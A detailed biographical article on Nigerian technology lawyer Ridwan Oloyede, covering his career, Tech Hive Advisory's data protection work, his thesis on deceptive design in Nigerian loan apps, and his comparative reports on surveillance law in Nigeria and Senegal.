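# Ridwan Oloyede: Nigerian technology lawyer and co-founder of Tech Hive Advisory

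## How did Ridwan Oloyede become a technology lawyer?

Ridwan Oloyede is a Nigerian lawyer who works on data protection, technology policy and the governance of artificial intelligence. He co-founded Tech Hive Advisory, a research and advisory firm, and leads its AI governance and technology policy teams. He is also a director of the Center for Law and Innovation, a pan-African legal centre in Kigali, Rwanda.

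The early part of this account comes almost entirely from Oloyede himself. His fullest version is in The PAL Magazine's *Ridwan Oloyede*, an undated interview from a series on young African lawyers. The interview is friendly and does not check his memories against other accounts. Other sources are available from late 2018 onwards (an article, conference listings and a university profile), and they support much of what he told the magazine.

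### The route to legal practice in Nigeria

To become a lawyer in Nigeria, a person earns a law degree, completes a course at the Nigerian Law School, and then joins the bar at a ceremony known as the call. A Nigerian human rights lawyer writing for Jury of Peers, a website of Loyola Law School in Los Angeles, describes the Nigerian Law School course as mandatory practical training.

Qualifying as a lawyer in Nigeria takes years. It took Ifonlaja, the best student of a recent Law School session, about seven. According to Positive Naija's *Oluwabusayo Olawale Ifonlaja Emerges Overall Best Graduating Student At Nigeria Law School*, Ifonlaja entered university in 2018 and finished in 2023, began Law School in January 2024, sat the last exam that November and joined the bar in July 2025.

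The call to the bar qualifies a Nigerian lawyer as both a barrister and a solicitor, able to argue cases in court or work outside it on contracts, company business and regulatory advice. This suited Oloyede, who liked law but disliked courtrooms.

### A field without a statute

Data protection law governs how organisations may collect, use, store and share information about identifiable people. Nigeria had no general data protection law when Oloyede was a student. Privacy depended on section 37 of the Constitution, which protects citizens' homes, correspondence and telephone conversations, and on separate rules for industries such as telecommunications and banking. *Nigeria Data Protection Regulation 2019*, a commentary by the Nigerian law firm Templars, describes a clamour for better rules. More than twenty other African countries had already passed data protection laws, starting with Cape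 Verde in 2001.

The first general rules came on 25 January 2019, when the National Information Technology Development Agency (NITDA) issued the Nigeria Data Protection Regulation (NDPR). Many of its concepts mirror the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), according to *Nigeria Issues New Data Protection Regulation*, a notice from the American law firm Hunton. The NDPR applied to everyone living in Nigeria, Nigerian citizens abroad and any organisation handling their personal data. To process such data, an organisation needed one of five legal grounds, which included consent, carrying out a contract and meeting a legal obligation.

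The NDPR's legal standing was its weak point, because it was an agency regulation rather than an act of the National Assembly. *The NDPR and the Data Protection Bill 2020*, by the accounting and consulting firm PwC, reported conflicting views on whether the regulation was enforceable and described it as too limited in form and scope to protect Nigerians' data adequately. A draft bill was before the Assembly in 2020, but Nigeria did not get a statute until 12 June 2023, when President Bola Tinubu signed the Nigeria Data Protection Act (NDPA), which set up the Nigeria Data Protection Commission to regulate data protection.

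The statute itself also has a large gap. Effoduh (2024) explains in *Towards the Implementation of Data Protection Measures to Safeguard Against Surveillance Abuse* that the NDPA frees authorities from many duties when they process data for national security. They must still follow the basic principles of processing, have a lawful basis, appoint a data protection officer and report breaches. But on Effoduh's reading, they need not ask for consent, tell people what they are doing with the data, or assess beforehand what harm the processing might cause.

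Oloyede was writing about data protection by November 2018, when Nigeria had no general law on the subject. The Nigeria Data Protection Regulation (NDPR) was issued two months later. He had worked on data protection for more than four years by the time Nigeria passed a statute on it.

### School and university

Oloyede started secondary school in the science stream but knew after a year that it was wrong for him. He was more interested in news and international politics, so he moved to the arts class, still with no career in mind. He then applied to a university to study political science, but it turned him down.

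The rejection made Oloyede reconsider, and he talked to a friend of his sister's, a senior law student. He said he liked the idea of law but not the courtroom part, and the student told him that a legal career could take several paths besides litigation. He remembers this conversation as what led him to law. He had no early wish to "defend humanity", as The PAL Magazine puts it, and says he was confused about his direction well into his degree.

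He studied law at Obafemi Awolowo University in Osun State, in south-west Nigeria. He called it one of the finest universities in Africa in Tilburg University's *Ridwan Oloyede*, a profile from January 2023, when he was taking a second degree in the Netherlands.

In his fourth year, a friend, Mayowa Ajileye, got him talking about the overlap between law and technology. The discussion led him to write his long essay, the dissertation that Nigerian law students complete before they graduate, on stem cell technology. Stem cell research raises legal questions about consent and the use of human tissue. His work on computers and personal data came later.

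Oloyede probably didn't add at least the stem cells to this story in hindsight. Africa Tech Summit's *Ridwan Oloyede*, a speaker biography from his first years in practice, lists biotechnology and biomedicine among the areas he liked to research, along with cybersecurity and data protection. He very likely supplied that text too, but he did so years before the magazine interview, when he had no career in technology policy to explain.

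### Litigation, and then Famsville Solicitors

He then went into litigation, the one branch of law he had meant to avoid, and stayed for two and a half years. The interview does not name the firm or describe the cases. He told the magazine that he never saw litigation as a long-term plan and that he resigned when he had had enough.

Soon afterwards he joined Famsville Solicitors. *Famsville Solicitors*, the firm's page on Mondaq, a website that publishes law firms' articles, describes a fast-growing commercial practice with an office in Ikoyi, Lagos. Dayo Adu was its managing partner. Africa Legal's *One Africa, One Standard* reports that the firm has since changed its name to Moroom Africa, with Adu still in charge.

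Oloyede recalls that at his job interview there, Adu told him his CV was full of "promise, and needs actual work". He now says Adu was right. Adu hired him anyway, and by Oloyede's account the firm let him establish and lead its technology law practice while he was still an early-stage associate, a junior lawyer with no share in the partnership.

Africa Tech Summit described Oloyede at the time as an associate and a member of the firm's "cybersecurity, technology, and privacy law practice group". The claim that he started or led the group rests only on his own account.

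The dates fit his version. *Other Research Assessment*, a catalogue of research on cybersecurity in Nigeria by the industry accreditation body CREST, lists an article that Oloyede wrote for Famsville in November 2018 on cyber threats and what Nigerian organisations could learn from the GDPR. Other Famsville pieces from the same month covered privacy in health care and the central bank's draft cybersecurity guideline for banks and payment companies. According to Mondaq, the firm also began contributing to its site that month. A burst of publishing on a new subject is what one would expect from a firm that had just given the subject to a keen junior lawyer, though it could have other causes.

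His article was timely. The GDPR had taken effect only that May, and it could apply to a Nigerian company that sold to people in the European Union. Two months after the article, NITDA issued a Nigerian regulation built on many of the same ideas, so a lawyer who already knew the GDPR could understand the new regulation more quickly.

In February 2019, less than three weeks after the NDPR came out, he spoke at a technology conference in Kigali that expected more than 400 people. Qwoted's *Africa Tech Summit Kigali 2019* lists mostly founders, investors and executives as speakers, along with a handful of lawyers, several of them partners in their firms. It lists Oloyede as "Associate Famsville Solicitors". His selection is a better sign of his standing than the adjectives in his biographies, because someone outside the firm had to choose him.

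He had little guidance. Few people around him were doing the work he wanted to do, and his friends joke that he "DIY-ed" his career. He learned partly by following Pat Walshe, a privacy specialist he did not know at the time and who later became a supporter. He also credits superiors and colleagues, including Adu, who the magazine says encouraged him "even when they did not fully understand what he was doing". This is believable, because in 2018 Nigeria had no general data protection law for a commercial firm to advise on, and a partner could fairly have wondered where the clients would come from.

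Besides technology law, Oloyede says he has practised labour and employment law and corporate law, and has done anti-bribery work. He presumably did some of this at Famsville, since Africa Legal describes Adu as a recognised authority on investigations, but Oloyede does not say so.

None of his published profiles gives the year of his call to the bar, or the dates on which he joined and left Famsville. He was there in November 2018 and in February 2019. He seems to have left by April 2020, because TheNigeriaLawyer's *Olumide Babalola LP, Emerald Consult and NBA YLF Organize Data Protection Webinar* (2020) lists a "Ridwan Oyedele", a partner at TechHive Advisory, among the speakers for an online class on the basics of data protection. The surname is wrong, but the first name, firm and subject all match, so this is very likely him.

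Oloyede also shared the platform at that class with Femi Daniel of NITDA, who was the agency's desk officer for the NDPR, according to Hogan Lovells' *Olufemi Daniel Esq* (2021). The biography credits Daniel's work with creating a data protection sector worth 5.5 billion naira and employing over 3,100 Nigerians. These figures deserve some suspicion because they come from a biography of the official responsible, but even a much smaller sector would have been a real change from 2018.

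### The master's degree at Tilburg

Oloyede was already running a firm when he went back to study for a master's in law and technology at Tilburg University in the Netherlands. He began the programme online from Nigeria, then moved to Tilburg to attend in person. When the university published its profile of him on 23 January 2023, he had been in the city for five months, had seven left, and expected to finish that summer. It was the only programme he had applied for, and he chose it partly because other international students had spoken well of it.

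The Tilburg University Fund paid part of the cost. The university introduces him as one of its scholarship holders in *Scholarships for students*, a page of its annual report.

The profile ends with an appeal to donors, so his praise for the teaching should not count for much. He was more specific about what he was learning, and said the course was improving his policy work through "more constructive concept framing and issue mapping". He seems to have meant that he was getting better at defining a new technology and identifying the legal questions it raises. That is closer to what a policy adviser does before any law exists than to telling a client whether it complies with the NDPR. He also said he could apply what he learned at Tilburg at once, unlike during his first degree, when he had no business of his own.

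The same profile is less reliable on his earlier career. It skips from his law degree in Nigeria to the founding of Tech Hive Advisory with two partners, omitting his work in litigation and at Famsville. The 2018 article and 2019 conference listing show that he did a good deal in between.

He completed the master's. PrivCon Nigeria's *Ridwan Oloyede*, a speaker biography for a privacy conference, and the magazine interview both list it among his qualifications, but neither gives the date of the award. If he kept to the timetable he described in January, he was in his last months at Tilburg when Tinubu signed the NDPA.

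At that point, he told Tilburg University that he did not intend to return to Nigeria just yet and could develop the business from anywhere in the world. He named as his example Ololade Shyllon, a lawyer who works on technology and human rights law in Africa. He wanted a global venture that used his knowledge of the African market and could be of value elsewhere.

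## What is Tech Hive Advisory, and what does he do there?

Tech Hive Advisory is the business Oloyede hoped to develop from abroad. It described itself in the Web Foundation's *TPDL Q&A Series* (2022) as a technology policy, research and advisory firm that serves private and public organisations. It helps them follow technology rules, trains their staff, and publishes reports on those rules.

### Founding and team

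Tech Hive's founding date and the names of Oloyede's co-founders are hard to establish. Tilburg University's profile said he had two founding partners but did not name them. In his interview with The PAL Magazine, he thanks his "co-founders", also without naming them.

The firm was probably founded in 2019 or early 2020, after his last known appearance for Famsville Solicitors and before the webinar listing that seems to describe him as a partner at Tech Hive. He also told the magazine that the firm built its first regulatory intelligence platform in 2020. In May 2022, the firm told the Web Foundation that it had published on deceptive design for three years, which would point to 2019. But it was rounding up, since in the same interview it dated a December 2020 report to "two years ago".

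Tech Hive Advisory's *About Us* lists twelve people, most of them policy analysts or team leads, but does not identify which of them founded the firm. The first person listed is Deji Sarumi, whose title is "Chief Fixer". Onyinye Nwokolo, the chief operating officer, became a partner while keeping that job, according to the firm's *Announcement of New Partner*.

Oloyede's title on the list is AI Governance and Technology Policy Lead. In an earlier version of the job, according to a speaker profile from ISSA, an association of information security professionals, he led the technology policy team, coordinated its policy interventions and worked closely with the research and regulatory intelligence teams. PrivCon Nigeria also lists him as a senior data consultant, so he advises clients as well as running the policy side.

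According to the same profile, the firm has a "footprint in Africa and Europe", which may refer to clients more than offices. Lexology's *Tech Hive Advisory Africa* lists one office, in Apo, a district of Abuja.

### The five services

The firm offers services in privacy and data protection, startup advisory, cybersecurity, regulatory intelligence, and research and technology policy. Tech Hive Advisory's *Reports* includes short warnings about particular cyberattacks, such as the August 2025 breach of Nx, a tool for software developers. The firm also publishes quarterly reports on Nigeria's National Assembly as part of its regulatory intelligence work, the systematic tracking of laws, bills and regulators' decisions. Its research covers ride-hailing, website cookies and copyright in AI-generated works, among other topics, and includes two editions of a report on AI regulation in Africa.

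Startup advisory is less visible. Judging by the course description in Tech Hive Advisory's *Skill up with the Hive*, it covers the checks investors make before funding a company, how shares are divided, and the laws that apply when a founder enters a new market.

Training looks like a sizeable business for the firm, though it is not one of the five services. The firm is an official training partner of the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), whose certificates many privacy specialists hold. It says it has trained more than 3,000 people across Africa, including over 400 certification holders.

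### The annual roundups

Tech Hive has published a survey of data protection in Africa for every year since 2020. The surveys appear to rely on monitoring publicly available information, which is the method Tech Hive says it uses for its similar series on Nigerian technology policy. They also include forecasts, which readers can check against the next year's edition.

In December 2024, Tech Hive Advisory held a public event with partner organisations and wrote up the discussion in its *Roundup on Data Protection in Africa 2024*. Cameroon, Ethiopia and Malawi passed data protection laws that year, and Botswana amended its own. Africa then had 40 such laws, about 36 of which explicitly covered automated decisions, with safeguards such as human oversight and a way to appeal. Enforcement was less consistent. Kenya's data protection authority issued a record number of sanctions, but there were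 reports of funding worries in Kenya, Mauritius, Nigeria and South Africa.

The speakers expected more enforcement in 2025, particularly in Angola, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. Tech Hive Advisory's *The Year of the Teeth* (2025) concluded that this had happened, and that regulators had moved from watching to settling disputes, levying fines and securing convictions. The firm was assessing its own forecast, but its *Bimonthly Update on Privacy in Africa* (2026) offers some support, counting more than 110 decisions by Kenya's authority in 2025. The update also puts the number of African data protection laws at about 45, after Burundi's National Assembly adopted one in January 2026.

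AlgeriaTech's *The Numbers That Changed the Narrative* similarly reports 44 countries with laws, at least 38 of them with a working authority. It credits its figures to Digital Policy Alert but repeats the phrase "the year of the teeth", so it may not be an independent check.

Oloyede was one of three speakers at the 2024 event. The firm's web page for the 2025 edition lists no author, so it is unclear how much of it he wrote.

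### Deceptive design and the loan apps

His authorship is much clearer in the firm's work on deceptive design, meaning interfaces that steer people against their own interests. For example, a shop's website might show a false countdown or hide the button that cancels a subscription. The designer Harry Brignull coined the older term, "dark patterns", in 2010.

*Understanding and Addressing the use of Deceptive Design in Nigeria's Digital Lending*, Oloyede's 2023 master's thesis at Tilburg, cites Tech Hive Advisory's earlier reports on the subject. He wrote the first, *Dark Design*, with the digital rights researcher Amanda Manyame in December 2020. In March 2022 he and two co-authors wrote another, on where marketing ends and deception begins.

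Between the two, Tech Hive Advisory investigated Nigeria's digital lenders, which offer small loans through phone apps to people whom banks turn away. Its report, *Digital Lending* (2021), used openly available information and open-source tools to examine the lenders' privacy, security, interest rates and interface design. According to Oloyede's thesis, the report found that 23% of the products used fake positive reviews to win trust. Some apps demanded access to sensitive parts of the phone, and some presented their privacy notices as contracts that the borrower had to accept. Victoria Adaramola is the first author. The thesis cites the rest only as "others", so it is unclear whether Oloyede was one of them.

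In his thesis, he examined the same market more closely. From 6 to 12 February 2023, the five apps in the study were installed and accounts were opened on them, and he documented their screens, privacy notices and terms of use.

| What he found | Apps, out of five | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No way to delete an account | 5 | Kashcash users kept getting messages after removing the app |
| Cost of the loan hidden until users had handed over their data | 4 | NowNowMoney revealed 21% interest, due in under seven days, at the last stage |
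| Privacy notice presented as an agreement | 3 | Spark Credit made users accept its notice on first opening the app |
| Messages shaming users who tried to leave | 3 | Spark Credit told them "Don't give up!" |
| Pop-ups about other borrowers that nobody could verify | 2 | Diamond Credit and NowNowMoney showed one every five to ten seconds |
| Trick questions | 1 | EaseMoni offered "Yes" or "Let me think", with no way to refuse |

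Spark Credit's privacy notice also claimed to comply with a Data Privacy Act of 2021, which does not exist in Nigeria.

The thesis provides good evidence about five apps in one week, but weaker evidence about the market, which had more than 130 approved lenders by April 2023, based on figures in TechCabal's *One-click debt-trap*. Anyone with a phone could have repeated the study. Oloyede acknowledges that he did not measure how the designs affected borrowers. The introduction also names PalmPay among the five apps, but the analysis covers Kashcash instead.

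His more contestable claim is that Nigeria's existing rules on consumers, credit and personal data are enough to deal with deceptive design, and that the problem is weak enforcement. Consent that a lender obtains through a trick question, for instance, is not valid under the NDPR. He also points out that new legislation in Nigeria is slow and difficult to pass.

Others working with the firm had taken the opposite view. In August 2022, Tech Hive, the Ikigai Innovation Initiative and the Web Foundation ran a two-day online event at which five teams from across Africa proposed policies on deceptive design. Adegoroye and Adaramola (2022), in *Tackling Deceptive Design Across the African Continent*, put legislation first among the resulting recommendations, although this could mean updating existing laws. They also recommended design audits, a fast complaints channel and common standards across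 Africa. A later policy brief on Nigeria and Kenya (Tech Hive Advisory, 2022) adopted several of these ideas and documented countdown timers, false prices, hidden charges and forced account creation on shopping, payment and flight-booking sites. Three other people wrote the brief, but ISSA lists Oloyede as part of a team drafting guidelines on deceptive design for African countries.

In his thesis, he calls Nigeria's legal framework sufficient, but when he compares it with the European Union's Consumer Credit Directive, he finds gaps in four areas: advertising, pre-contract information, checks on whether a borrower can repay, and the right to withdraw. He recommends amending existing laws to add safeguards, so he seems to mean that Nigeria does not need a separate statute on deceptive design, which is a narrower claim and easier to defend.

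He has kept to this position. He was a panellist at an August 2025 webinar where the advice to regulators was to strengthen enforcement instead of "multiplying laws", according to Tech Hive Advisory's *The Hive Pulse Point Webinar Post-Event Summary* (2025). He told TechCabal that a general law already exists "for every layer of problem", if regulators are willing to use it.

TechCabal, working with the Center for Collaborative Investigative Journalism, reported the case of Micheal Orji, a construction engineer in Lagos who had repaid a loan from the lender Newcredit and deleted its app. Years later, a loan of 290,000 naira (about $200) that he had never requested arrived in his bank account, and the lender began calling his contacts to shame him. Oloyede said Orji's Newcredit account had probably stayed active after he deleted the app, a flaw Oloyede had found in all five apps in 2023.

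In July 2025, Nigeria's consumer protection commission introduced new rules requiring lenders to get a borrower's explicit consent before paying out any money. A company that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to 100 million naira or 1% of annual turnover, whichever is higher. The rules partly support Oloyede's case, because the commission acted without waiting for a separate statute on deceptive design, but it evidently thought lenders needed more specific rules than the general laws provided.

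### Podcast, tools and games

Oloyede has also tried to explain data protection to people who don't read legal reports. *Speaker details*, from a September 2023 International Bar Association conference, lists him as co-founder of the podcast Privacy Bar & Bants and of PrivacyLensAfrica, which uses visual guides to compare the laws of different countries. He also co-created Privacy Guide Africa, which offers self-assessment toolkits and games to help organisations work out what the law requires of them. His profiles give no audience figures for any of the three.

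He told The PAL Magazine that two more products were in development. One is a compliance product for Africa and the Middle East, which grew out of the 2020 regulatory intelligence platform. The firm had kept that platform for internal use and was rebuilding it for the public. There is no sign that it has launched.

The other was an educational platform with games, backed by "one of the world's largest technology companies". This is very likely the Legal Basis Project, which Tech Hive launched in Abuja on 13 October 2025 with support from Meta, the owner of Facebook and WhatsApp. The description fits closely, but neither Oloyede nor the firm has said they are the same.

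The NDPA recognises six legal bases for using someone's data, one more than the NDPR did. Tech Hive Advisory's *The Legal Basis Project* (2025) describes a free website that explains all six with everyday examples and offers a decision tree for choosing among them, a tool for writing privacy notices, and games. The site sets no cookies and does not track its users, according to Techpoint Africa's *Inside LegalBasis.ng, the Platform Changing How Nigerians Learn About Data Protection*.

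A second phase followed in 2026. Felix's *Digital Economy*, a report for the News Agency of Nigeria, lists new tools for auditing an organisation's legal bases and recording how it uses data, along with a chatbot named Paddy. Ololade Shyllon, the lawyer whose career Oloyede had cited as an example while at Tilburg, spoke at the launch as Meta's privacy policy director for the region. She said the site had drawn 4,360 unique visitors in its first six months, and its videos 1.58 million views. The visitor count is the better guide to how many people used the tools, and it is modest. Shyllon also reported a survey in which users could identify the right legal basis but often failed to document it, which may explain why the second phase concentrates on documentation.

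### Clients and funders

Tech Hive Advisory says on its projects site that it works with government, regulators, businesses, researchers and development partners, but it does not name its clients. It also publishes assessments of companies and regulators. PrivCon Nigeria says Oloyede has advised global and African companies on data protection and AI governance.

It is more open about particular projects, and acknowledges contributing to a report on data localisation and mobile money by GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association. Meta's backing for the Legal Basis Project is also public, and The Guardian Nigeria's *Legal Basis* (2025) calls Meta the project's "principal partner". The launch reports do not include the amount Meta paid.

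The firm's projects site also lists the Meta-Supported Initiatives for Data Protection. According to The Guardian Nigeria's *NDPC, Meta launch initiative to strengthen data protection in Nigeria*, the programme came out of a court-approved settlement in 2025, which followed the Nigeria Data Protection Commission's investigation of Meta's handling of data. As part of the settlement, Meta agreed to support two years of public data protection work. Onyemachi (2026), in *NDPC, Meta Launch Data Protection Initiative in Nigeria after $32.8m Settlement*, reported the programme's launch that June.

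Tech Hive says its part in the programme is to provide practical tools, research, awareness campaigns and professional development, but does not say who pays for it. The Legal Basis Project also began in 2025 with funding from Meta, but the press reports on its two launches do not connect it to the settlement.

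## What has he done in African digital rights and data protection networks?

Oloyede's speaker profiles list more than a dozen memberships, fellowships and board seats outside Tech Hive. The best documented is his membership in the African Digital Rights Network (ADRN). The Institute of Development Studies, a British research body, convenes the network. According to the institute's *State surveillance of citizens going unchecked across Africa* (2021), the network consists of 30 activists, analysts and academics from 12 African countries.

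Oloyede's main work for the ADRN was on state surveillance. *Surveillance Law in Africa* (Roberts, Mohamed Ali et al., 2021) compared the laws of six countries, and he wrote the reports on Nigeria and Senegal.

### How the review worked

Tony Roberts, a research fellow at the institute, edited the review. Mohamed Farahat covered Egypt and Sudan, and Grace Mutung'u covered Kenya and South Africa. The country authors all answered the same 12 questions, on matters such as the government's reasons for surveillance, the laws that allow it and court cases about it.

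The team worked between April and August 2021, using only legislation and published sources because of the pandemic and a limited budget. Its evidence on what security agencies actually do therefore comes from journalists and campaign groups. The team wanted countries from a range of regions and language groups, but its choice also depended on which countries mattered to its funder, Omidyar Network, and where legal scholars were available.

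The original plan was to measure African laws against those of Europe, Britain and the United States. The team dropped it, partly because American and British agencies had themselves carried out unlawful mass surveillance, and partly because the researchers objected to always treating Western law as the standard. They used three international frameworks instead:

- the International Principles on the Application of Human Rights to Communications Surveillance, which civil society groups wrote in 2013 and more than 600 organisations signed
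- a draft legal instrument on government surveillance, produced in 2018 under the United Nations expert on privacy
- the African Commission's 2019 declaration on freedom of expression and access to information

None of the three is a binding treaty, but they largely agree, and the team drew nine principles from them. The table gives the review's summary of how well Nigeria and Senegal met these principles.

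| Principle | Nigeria | Senegal |
|---|---|---|
| A competent judge approves surveillance in advance | Yes, except in emergencies | Yes, under the criminal procedure code |
| Only agencies named in law may carry it out, within set limits | Regulations name the agencies, but others buy equipment too | Intelligence agents must act within the law |
| The law closely defines the legitimate aims | Five aims, with "national security" undefined | A short list for intelligence work, but the cybercrime law reaches further |
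| There are reasonable grounds for suspicion | A judge must find the alleged facts persuasive | Required, but undefined |
| No less intrusive method would work | Required, but police often search journalists' phones without warrants | Required, but the test is unclear |
| Scope and duration are in proportion to the threat | No test, though applications must state target and duration | Required, with the public prosecutor as judge |
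| The target is notified afterwards | No | No |
| The public gets annual figures | No, only the attorney general gets a report | No |
| An independent body oversees the system | No | No |

### Nigeria and Senegal

Oloyede found that Nigerian law had some safeguards. Under the Lawful Interception of Communications Regulations of 2019, an agency normally needs a warrant before it listens to calls or reads messages. In an emergency it can start without one, but it must apply to a judge within 48 hours or stop.

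The regulations are weakest in protecting the person under surveillance. Anyone with a grievance about an interception can ask the Federal High Court to review it, but the judge hears the warrant application without telling the target, and nobody has to tell the target later. Oloyede wrote that people often find out only when the police arrest them or when the evidence appears at their trial.

He gave examples of secrecy and misuse. In 2018, police used data from a phone company to arrest the journalist Samuel Ogundipe. They also used call records to find a man who ran a parody Twitter account in the name of a former president, and held him for 54 days. Some state governors had reportedly bought surveillance tools to spy on opponents. Federal spending was also large, at nearly 46 billion naira (about $128 million) in 2017.

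He lists the police, the Department of State Security and the National Security Adviser's office as the agencies that may intercept communications under the 2019 regulations, but the Global Network Initiative, which works with technology companies on privacy and free expression, names only the last two.

Senegal looked better in some respects. It had passed a data protection law in 2008 and had an authority that published quarterly reports, while Nigeria in 2021 still had neither a data protection statute nor an independent authority. Senegal's courts were also mostly independent. But its intelligence law had the public prosecutor supervise the agencies, and people could not appeal interception orders under the criminal procedure code.

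Senegal also required permission for encryption with keys longer than 128 bits. Oloyede treated this as a way of weakening encryption, although a 128-bit key is still secure in the most widely used ciphers. The permission requirement itself is probably the stronger objection.

The review is inconsistent about Senegal and South Africa. Its summary says Senegal made the second-highest number of surveillance requests of any country that the phone company Orange served. Oloyede's chapter says the number was the second-highest in Africa, in 2016, and cites Orange's transparency report, so his version is safer to rely on. He credits South Africa with an independent oversight board, but the summary of Mutung'u's chapter says no body there is independent enough to meet the standard.

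### Subscriber records without a judge

The clearest example in his Nigeria report is about who can identify a phone number's owner. Rules from 2011 required Nigerians to register their SIM cards and phone companies to send the records to a central database at the Nigerian Communications Commission, the telecoms regulator.

In the Nigerian Communications Commission's *Draft Regulations for the Registration of Telephone Subscribers* (2011), these records included fingerprints, a facial image, date of birth, home address, occupation and mother's maiden name.

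A security agency that wanted a record had to write to the Commission and explain why. The request had to come from an officer with at least the rank of Assistant Commissioner of Police, or the equivalent in another agency. If the Commission agreed, it handed over the record, with no judge involved at any stage.

The Commission could refuse a request that would breach the Constitution or another law. Oloyede said this "appears to be a safeguard", and his caution seems right, because the Commission decided alone on a request from another part of the government and the subscriber had no chance to object.

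The draft also opened the database to many more agencies than the interception rules did, including the financial crimes commission, the Federal Road Safety Corps and any other federal security agency.

For a journalist's source, the name in a subscriber record may be the only thing that needs hiding. For many investigations, though, it is fair to defend the arrangement on the grounds that a subscriber record is less private than a phone call. Nigerian rules draw a similar distinction. Under separate regulations from 2019, the police can get "basic" information from a phone company with a letter from a senior officer, but need a court order for the rest.

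Roberts (2021), in *Surveillance laws are failing to protect privacy rights*, used the same example to show how surveillance can escape a judge's supervision.

Security agencies may not always have needed even the written request. In *It's illegal for anyone to ask NCC, ministry for any subscriber's data*, Odutola (2021) quoted the communications minister, Isa Pantami, as saying that they could sometimes get people's information without going to the regulator, because the president had approved it.

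### The security argument

Governments say they need these powers to protect people, and Nigeria and Senegal do face real threats. Nigeria faces the Islamist group Boko Haram and armed kidnappers. Senegal has a separatist conflict in the Casamance region and worries about terrorism spreading from the Sahel. Pantami later told reporters that access to the national identity database would help the security services catch kidnappers, according to Sundiata Post.

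Oloyede accepts part of this argument. The Thomson Reuters Foundation story *Africa urged to wake up to growing state surveillance threat* (Harrisberg, 2021) quoted him as saying that surveillance can be necessary "when granted by a court of law to prevent terrorism or serious crimes". He also called the review "a wake-up call for everyone on the continent". His Senegal chapter includes a case where surveillance seems to have worked. The authorities monitored the calls of Muktar Diokhane, a man linked to Boko Haram, who later received a 20-year sentence.

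So the disagreement is mostly about limits. In response to governments, the review argues that they end up using counterterrorism powers against journalists, activists and political rivals. It also points out that South Africa expanded its surveillance without facing a terrorist threat like Kenya's. If terrorism were the real reason for these powers, one would expect them to match the threat more closely.

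This is a good argument for having a judge and an outside watchdog, because a few serious abuses are enough to show the need for them. It is less convincing about how surveillance is normally used. Roberts and colleagues write that governments use their powers most often on people who are not terrorists, but Nigeria and Senegal publish no figures to settle this, and abuses that reach the newspapers are unlikely to be typical. Oloyede himself called for more research on how many cases rely on surveillance evidence, and what kinds.

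### His remedies

Oloyede's main proposal for Nigeria was an independent body to review surveillance decisions and the sharing of intelligence with other countries. He also wanted agencies to notify their targets, assess the effect on human rights before using new tools, and publish annual reports. He argued that the telecoms regulator's rules should put a judge in charge.

He asked for less new law on loan apps, where he thought Nigeria's existing rules were broadly sufficient. The difference makes sense because a regulator can enforce existing rules against a lender, but nobody outside the Nigerian government had the job of checking its security agencies.

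He also recommended strategic litigation, which means bringing court cases chosen to change the law as well as to help the person suing. The model was South Africa, where the Constitutional Court ruled against mass surveillance in 2021 and found the main interception law defective, partly because it did not require the authorities to tell people afterwards that they had been monitored.

Court cases in Nigeria were less encouraging. Paradigm Initiative, a pan-African digital rights group, sued for details of a $40 million surveillance contract and lost, though it won a similar case about two satellites. It also challenged the Cybercrimes Act, which made phone and internet companies keep customers' data for two years, and lost twice. The Court of Appeal held that this was necessary for detecting and investigating crime. The group's appeal to the Supreme Court was still pending when Oloyede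 wrote, so his faith in litigation rested more on results in South Africa and Kenya than on those in Nigeria.

### What has changed in Nigeria since 2021

Nigeria fully adopted one of Oloyede's recommendations, a general data protection law, when it enacted the Nigeria Data Protection Act (NDPA) in 2023. But the Act does little about the surveillance he wrote about, because of the national security exemptions Effoduh described.

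Nigeria has also narrowed the offence of cyberstalking in its Cybercrimes Act. The National Assembly's *Cybercrimes (Prohibition, Prevention, etc) (Amendment) Act, 2024*, in force since 28 February 2024, limits the offence to pornographic messages and those likely to cause a breakdown of law and threaten life, according to Mondaq's *The National Assembly Amends the Cybercrimes (Prohibition, Prevention, etc) Act*.

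The amendment also changes the data retention rule that Oloyede had called excessive. Companies must now keep and protect the data in line with the NDPA, according to Folegal, a Nigerian legal blog. This should improve how companies look after the records, but they still have to keep them.

New regulations on subscriber records followed in 2022, and Adedipe confirms in *SIM Registration in Nigeria* that they now govern SIM registration. They probably did not add a requirement for a judge to approve security agencies' access to the subscriber database. The Nigerian Communications Commission's 2021 draft kept a clause on that access, and Odutola reported that it still required only a request from a sufficiently senior officer.

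The consultation gave the Commission little reason to reconsider. The Nigerian Communications Commission's *Report of the Public Inquiry on the Registration of Telephone Subscribers Regulations* lists five organisations that sent comments before the inquiry: four telecoms companies and a subscribers' association. None was a digital rights group, although the inquiry took place in October 2021, the month the ADRN published its review.

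Meanwhile, the database has become more useful to investigators. The Nigerian Communications Commission's *Business Rules for the Registration of Communications Subscribers Regulations 2022* (2025) require a national identity number for almost every new SIM, with an exception for foreigners staying less than two years. For now, companies must still send names and biometrics to the central database. The rules also call for a way to count all the SIMs a person holds across networks. They mention the NDPA, but an anonymous phone number is now harder for most people to get than when Oloyede wrote.

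### Other networks

His other affiliations are harder to assess. The fullest list comes from PrivCon Nigeria, and the International Bar Association has a nearly identical one from September 2023. Speakers usually supply these biographies themselves, so the match adds little evidence that the lists are accurate.

Besides the ADRN, profiles of Oloyede list the Africa Law and Tech Network, the Privacy Alliance and the Africa Data Governance Initiative. PrivCon Nigeria's profile also lists AfroLeadership. Members of such networks typically share information and sometimes work together on research or campaigns, but can also do very little. None of the profiles connects him to a particular project at these four.

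In earlier profiles, Africa Tech Summit also called him a member of the NetRights Coalition while he was at Famsville, and African Liberty lists him in the Nigerian chapter of the Internet Society. African Liberty says he wrote policy briefs on cross-border data and Africa's free trade agreement and worked on a privacy framework for children online, but it does not connect this work to either group.

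The evidence of his work with Paradigm Initiative is firmer, though the organization is not on his list of affiliations. In 2020 it published his comparison of the Digital Rights and Freedom Bill with other Nigerian laws. The bill would have set rules for surveillance and protected privacy online, and in his ADRN report a year later, he urged the legislature to pass it.

### Boards and expert roles

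Both profiles list Oloyede as a trustee of the African Biodata Foundation and an advisory board member of an organisation called the Continental Approach. The trusteeship is formally the weightier role, because trustees normally share legal responsibility for an organisation's money and purpose, while an advisory board gives advice that the organisation can ignore. It also fits his dissertation, which was on stem cells. There is no traceable work by him in either role.

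The profiles also describe him as an expert at the data protection unit of the Council of Europe. The Council is a human rights organisation, separate from the European Union, and is responsible for Convention 108, an international data protection treaty that Senegal has joined. The profiles do not describe what he did in this role or when he held it.

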